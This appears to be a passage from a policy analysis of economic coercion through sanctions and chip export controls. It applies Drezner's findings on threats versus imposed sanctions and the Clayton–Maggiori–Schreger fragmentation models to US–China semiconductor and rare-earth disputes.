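*The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner 2003) explains why imposed sanctions are the hard cases, so that a researcher who studies only those is studying mostly failures. A target that believes a threat and would rather concede than suffer the sanctions concedes before anyone imposes them. Sanctions are imposed only when the target would rather suffer them, doubts the threat or fears that conceding will invite more demands. If both sides knew everything about each other and could split the issue in any proportion, threats would always work and no government would have to carry one out.

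Drezner tested this on 195 American cases about trade barriers, workers' rights and the environment, areas where officials must formally announce a threat. The United States won significant concessions in 66.7% of cases when it only threatened sanctions, compared with 41.7% when it imposed them. The gap was widest for labour standards, where 15 of 26 threats worked but none of the seven imposed sanctions did. For trade, threats succeeded 56% of the time and sanctions 33%, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The trade cases used Section 301, the law the Trump administration turned to in 2026 after the Supreme Court struck down its emergency tariffs.

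The 66.7% figure overstates how often threats work because it leaves out the threats that failed and led to sanctions. If all 60 cases in which sanctions were imposed began with a threat, as the formal procedure suggests, threats alone succeeded in 90 of 195 cases, again 46%. A government that announces a chip restriction can probably expect slightly worse than even odds that the threat alone will work.

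The data give some support to the conditions about losses. *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) tested which factors predict success in these data. *Using the Carrot as the Stick* reports its finding that threats of severe cost succeed far more often than others. *Using the Carrot as the Stick* also argues that American threats work better against countries that already receive American aid, since those countries have more to lose. Taiwan and South Korea don't rely on aid, but they depend on American weapons in a similar way.

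These samples have limits as a guide to the chip disputes. The data stop in 2005, before anyone used a foundry as leverage. The United States was the main sender in 48% of the cases compiled by Morgan and colleagues, while China appears more often as a target than as a main sender. Coders closed a case a year after the sender stopped mentioning the threat, although a lapsed threat can still worry its target. Two coders often gave the same settlement different scores out of ten, but they usually agreed on which side had done better. Most importantly, the samples leave out private threats. Drezner notes that targets hide their concessions to avoid looking weak, and senders hide them to spare their allies embarrassment. The Dutch decision to let an EUV licence lapse in 2019 could easily have stayed secret.

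In the cases that drag on, both sides usually expect to quarrel again. Drezner argues that governments in that position resist even a good deal, because each fears that a concession now will weaken it in the next dispute. The United States and China are in that position over chips, which may be why they keep exchanging short suspensions but neither has traded away its main controls.

### Why targets prepare in advance

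A country that expects threats can also spend money beforehand to reduce the harm they would do. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models this choice. Governments first set subsidies and restrictions for their own firms. A dominant power then makes each foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the firm must meet the power's demands or lose access to the inputs the power controls. A firm accepts any demand that costs less than losing access, so the power raises its demands to that limit, and the target keeps only what it would have had without the power's inputs.

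Suppose a country's industry earns 100 using American chips and would earn 40 without them. Washington can demand concessions worth up to 60, which would leave the country with 40. The country then subsidises a domestic chip. It would now earn 60 without American chips but only 90 with them, because it buys fewer of the better chips. Washington can now demand only 30, and the country keeps 60. The country gains 20 and Washington loses 30, so together they are 10 worse off.

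In the simplest version of the model, every country stops using the dominant power's product entirely, because that power would take any benefit from using it. They all end up worse off than if no country had been able to coerce. The paper calls this outcome stark, and in the fuller version countries only tend toward it. When one country leaves a shared network, such as a payments system, the network also becomes less useful to the rest, which pushes them to leave too.

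In the model, the dominant power always does better by committing to take a small enough share than by making no commitment, and other countries gain too. In the example, if Washington could bind itself never to take more than 35, the country would keep 65 by relying on American chips and 60 by building its own, so it would not build. Washington would get 35 instead of 30. If the power reserves too large a share, countries may still leave its network. Clayton and colleagues suggest that international trade bodies may help the powers that founded them make such commitments. The December 2024 exemption did something similar on a small scale, because Washington gave up direct control of Dutch and Japanese exports and both countries had less reason to find substitutes for American parts. That commitment is weak, though, because the Commerce Department can withdraw it by regulation.

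The model exaggerates the incentive to prepare because it gives the target no bargaining power, so each one-unit improvement in the target's fallback improves its result by a full unit. If the two parties split the gain evenly, as in the bargaining formula, its result improves by only half a unit. In that case, a government should spend on a substitute only if a dollar of subsidy improves its fallback by more than two dollars. The model also assumes that the threat is always believable, because the power loses nothing by cutting off one small firm. That assumption fits Megaspeed well but ASML poorly. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) argues that a firm is easier to press than a government, because the firm considers only its own losses, not its country's. Governments are worth pressing when they can control firms that the power can't reach directly.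 Washington has followed roughly this pattern, using the Entity List on companies and tariffs or licences on Malaysia's government.

### Measurements on chips

Clayton and colleagues also propose a way to measure how much a country would lose if another cut it off. Leaving out a constant, the loss is

Ω × 1/(σ − 1) × (−ln(1 − ω))

Here Ω is the share of the target's spending that goes on the product, σ measures how easily buyers can switch to another source, and ω is the share of supply that the threatening power controls. The last term rises steeply as ω approaches 100%, from 0.51 at 40% control and 0.69 at 50% to 1.9 at 85% and 3.0 at 95%. A new supplier that takes ten points of the market therefore reduces the threat six times as much when the threatening power starts with 95% of supply as when it starts with 50%.

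The International Energy Agency put China's share of rare-earth refining at 90% in 2023 and 85% in 2025. By the formula, that five-point drop reduced China's power over an average buyer by about 18%. The formula uses each country's own purchases, which a world share only approximates. It also assumes that buyers have time to adjust, so it is of little use for judging China's power over a carmaker with three weeks of stock.

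Clayton, Coppola and colleagues (2026), in *Geoeconomic Pressure*, measured how companies respond to government pressure by using language models to read earnings calls and analysts' reports and record which policies each firm mentioned. They counted a response only if the firm said the policy had caused it. Chips and chipmaking made up 45% of the sectors governments used for pressure through export controls, and metals and minerals another 15%. The United States imposed 63% of the controls firms mentioned and China 12%, while China was the target of 64%. Their worked example is ASML, which faced a demand to stop selling to China and a threat to apply the foreign direct product rule.

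Firms that faced tariffs mostly changed their prices, while firms that faced export controls were more likely to invest in research. The effect of facing export controls on the chance that a firm reported more research was about 30 percentage points larger for Chinese firms than for others, after controlling for industry and date. This is the best evidence so far that chip controls prompt the reaction the model predicts. But it shows only that firms announced research, not that the research produced a usable chip. Chinese firms also have a reason to tell investors and their government that they are working on replacements.

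### How threats backfire

The most widely discussed risk is faster substitution, because a refinery or chip plant built for fear of a cut-off keeps competing after the dispute ends. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) gives a software example in which DeepSeek reportedly trained models on a few thousand H800s, an Nvidia chip with slower connections, by reorganising the work to need less bandwidth. The paper also observes that export controls have rarely stopped a technology from spreading in the long run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarises a model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls speed up the rival's own chip development and very lax ones let evasion continue. In the model, the country imposing them does best with controls between these extremes that it can enforce and its own firms can afford. Officials can't use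 the model to work out where today's rules fall on that scale.

An empty threat makes the next one less believable. Suppose a target thinks a government is equally likely to carry out 90% of its threats or 30% of them. It then sees a 60% chance that the next threat will be carried out. After one empty threat, it lowers that estimate to 37.5%, whereas a fulfilled threat would have raised it only to 75%. Trump announced a 100% chip tariff in August 2025 and had not imposed it by late November 2026, and he may not impose his tax on data centres abroad either. Investors and foreign ministers have been watching both.

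When a government trades away one export control, as Washington did when it allowed H20 sales again in return for magnets, it shows that its other controls are negotiable too. Allies become harder to persuade, and some firms will wait to see whether a rule lasts before spending money to comply with it.

Buyers and sellers can both play rivals off against each other. Washington gains leverage when Malaysia and Thailand compete to look cooperative, or when Qatar and Saudi Arabia each want the terms that Abu Dhabi got. Buyers gain leverage when American officials fear losing them to Huawei, and officials who overestimate Huawei will make concessions to prevent a switch that couldn't happen. Companies also play their suppliers off against each other, as OpenAI did with the chip designers. Sellers competing for buyers relax their terms, and the terms governments relax are usually the security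 conditions.

Controls also lead to counter-controls. China banned gallium exports to the United States a day after Washington widened its chip rules in December 2024, and announced its large rare-earth package ten days after the 50 percent rule. Drezner lists countersanctions among the main reasons punishing a great power is risky. Each side has an incentive to build up restrictions that it can trade away later, so the average level of restriction can rise even when every summit ends in a truce. When truces are short, a delayed meeting or a badly timed American rule could accidentally bring back China's suspended package. Much of the damage would fall on companies in third countries, as it did on Honda.

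A negotiator close to a deal is also tempted to give up security terms, because investment totals and chip numbers make headlines at signing, while limits on who may rent the chips prevent harm that might come years later and never be noticed. When the July 2026 rule freed G42 from the licences that had carried such limits, officials were rewarding a wartime partner and had no visible reason to think the original risk had gone away.

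### Would they have agreed anyway?

A concession that follows a threat may have had another cause. TSMC would have made some of its American investments without a tariff deal, and Taiwan has its own reasons to keep advanced processors out of China. G42 might have replaced its Huawei equipment simply because Nvidia's was better.

The best evidence of influence comes from governments that reversed a decision they had already made. The Dutch licensed the EUV sale in 2018 and then let the licence lapse, and the minister who took control of Nexperia suspended his own order seven weeks later. It is hard to argue that either reversal would have happened anyway. The United States also reversed itself twice under Chinese pressure over minerals, but the evidence of influence is stronger for the 50 percent rule than for the H20. It shelved the rule a month after publishing it, and China's threatened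 package is the obvious explanation. The officials who restored H20 sales had also been hearing from Nvidia for months, and some of them already wanted to sell the chip, so China's pressure over magnets may have just given them a reason to do so.

Circumstances also changed during several of the talks. The war with Iran made the UAE more valuable to Washington, the Supreme Court removed the tariff threat that had produced Malaysia's promises, and the memory shortage protected South Korea. The same threats and promises had less effect a few months earlier or later, which is hard to explain if the negotiators deserve the credit.

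Some apparent concessions may also turn out to be empty. Drezner counted a concession as significant only if the target changed its rules and then enforced them. The Dutch and Japanese controls pass that test, and so do Malaysia's permits if officials enforce them. Malaysia has not yet enacted its data-centre law, and nobody can judge the Taiwanese and Korean investment pledges for several years. A count made today would probably overstate what the threats achieved.

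A list of threats can also understate American power, because it omits targets that comply before anyone threatens them. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit American limits, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers as soon as the 2022 rules appeared.

Comparing countries that faced pressure with similar ones that didn't would help separate these explanations. India and Malaysia are the closest to such a pair. Malaysia made more promises about American controls than India did, but only Malaysia was on the November list of risky destinations, probably because its Chinese customers mattered more than its promises.
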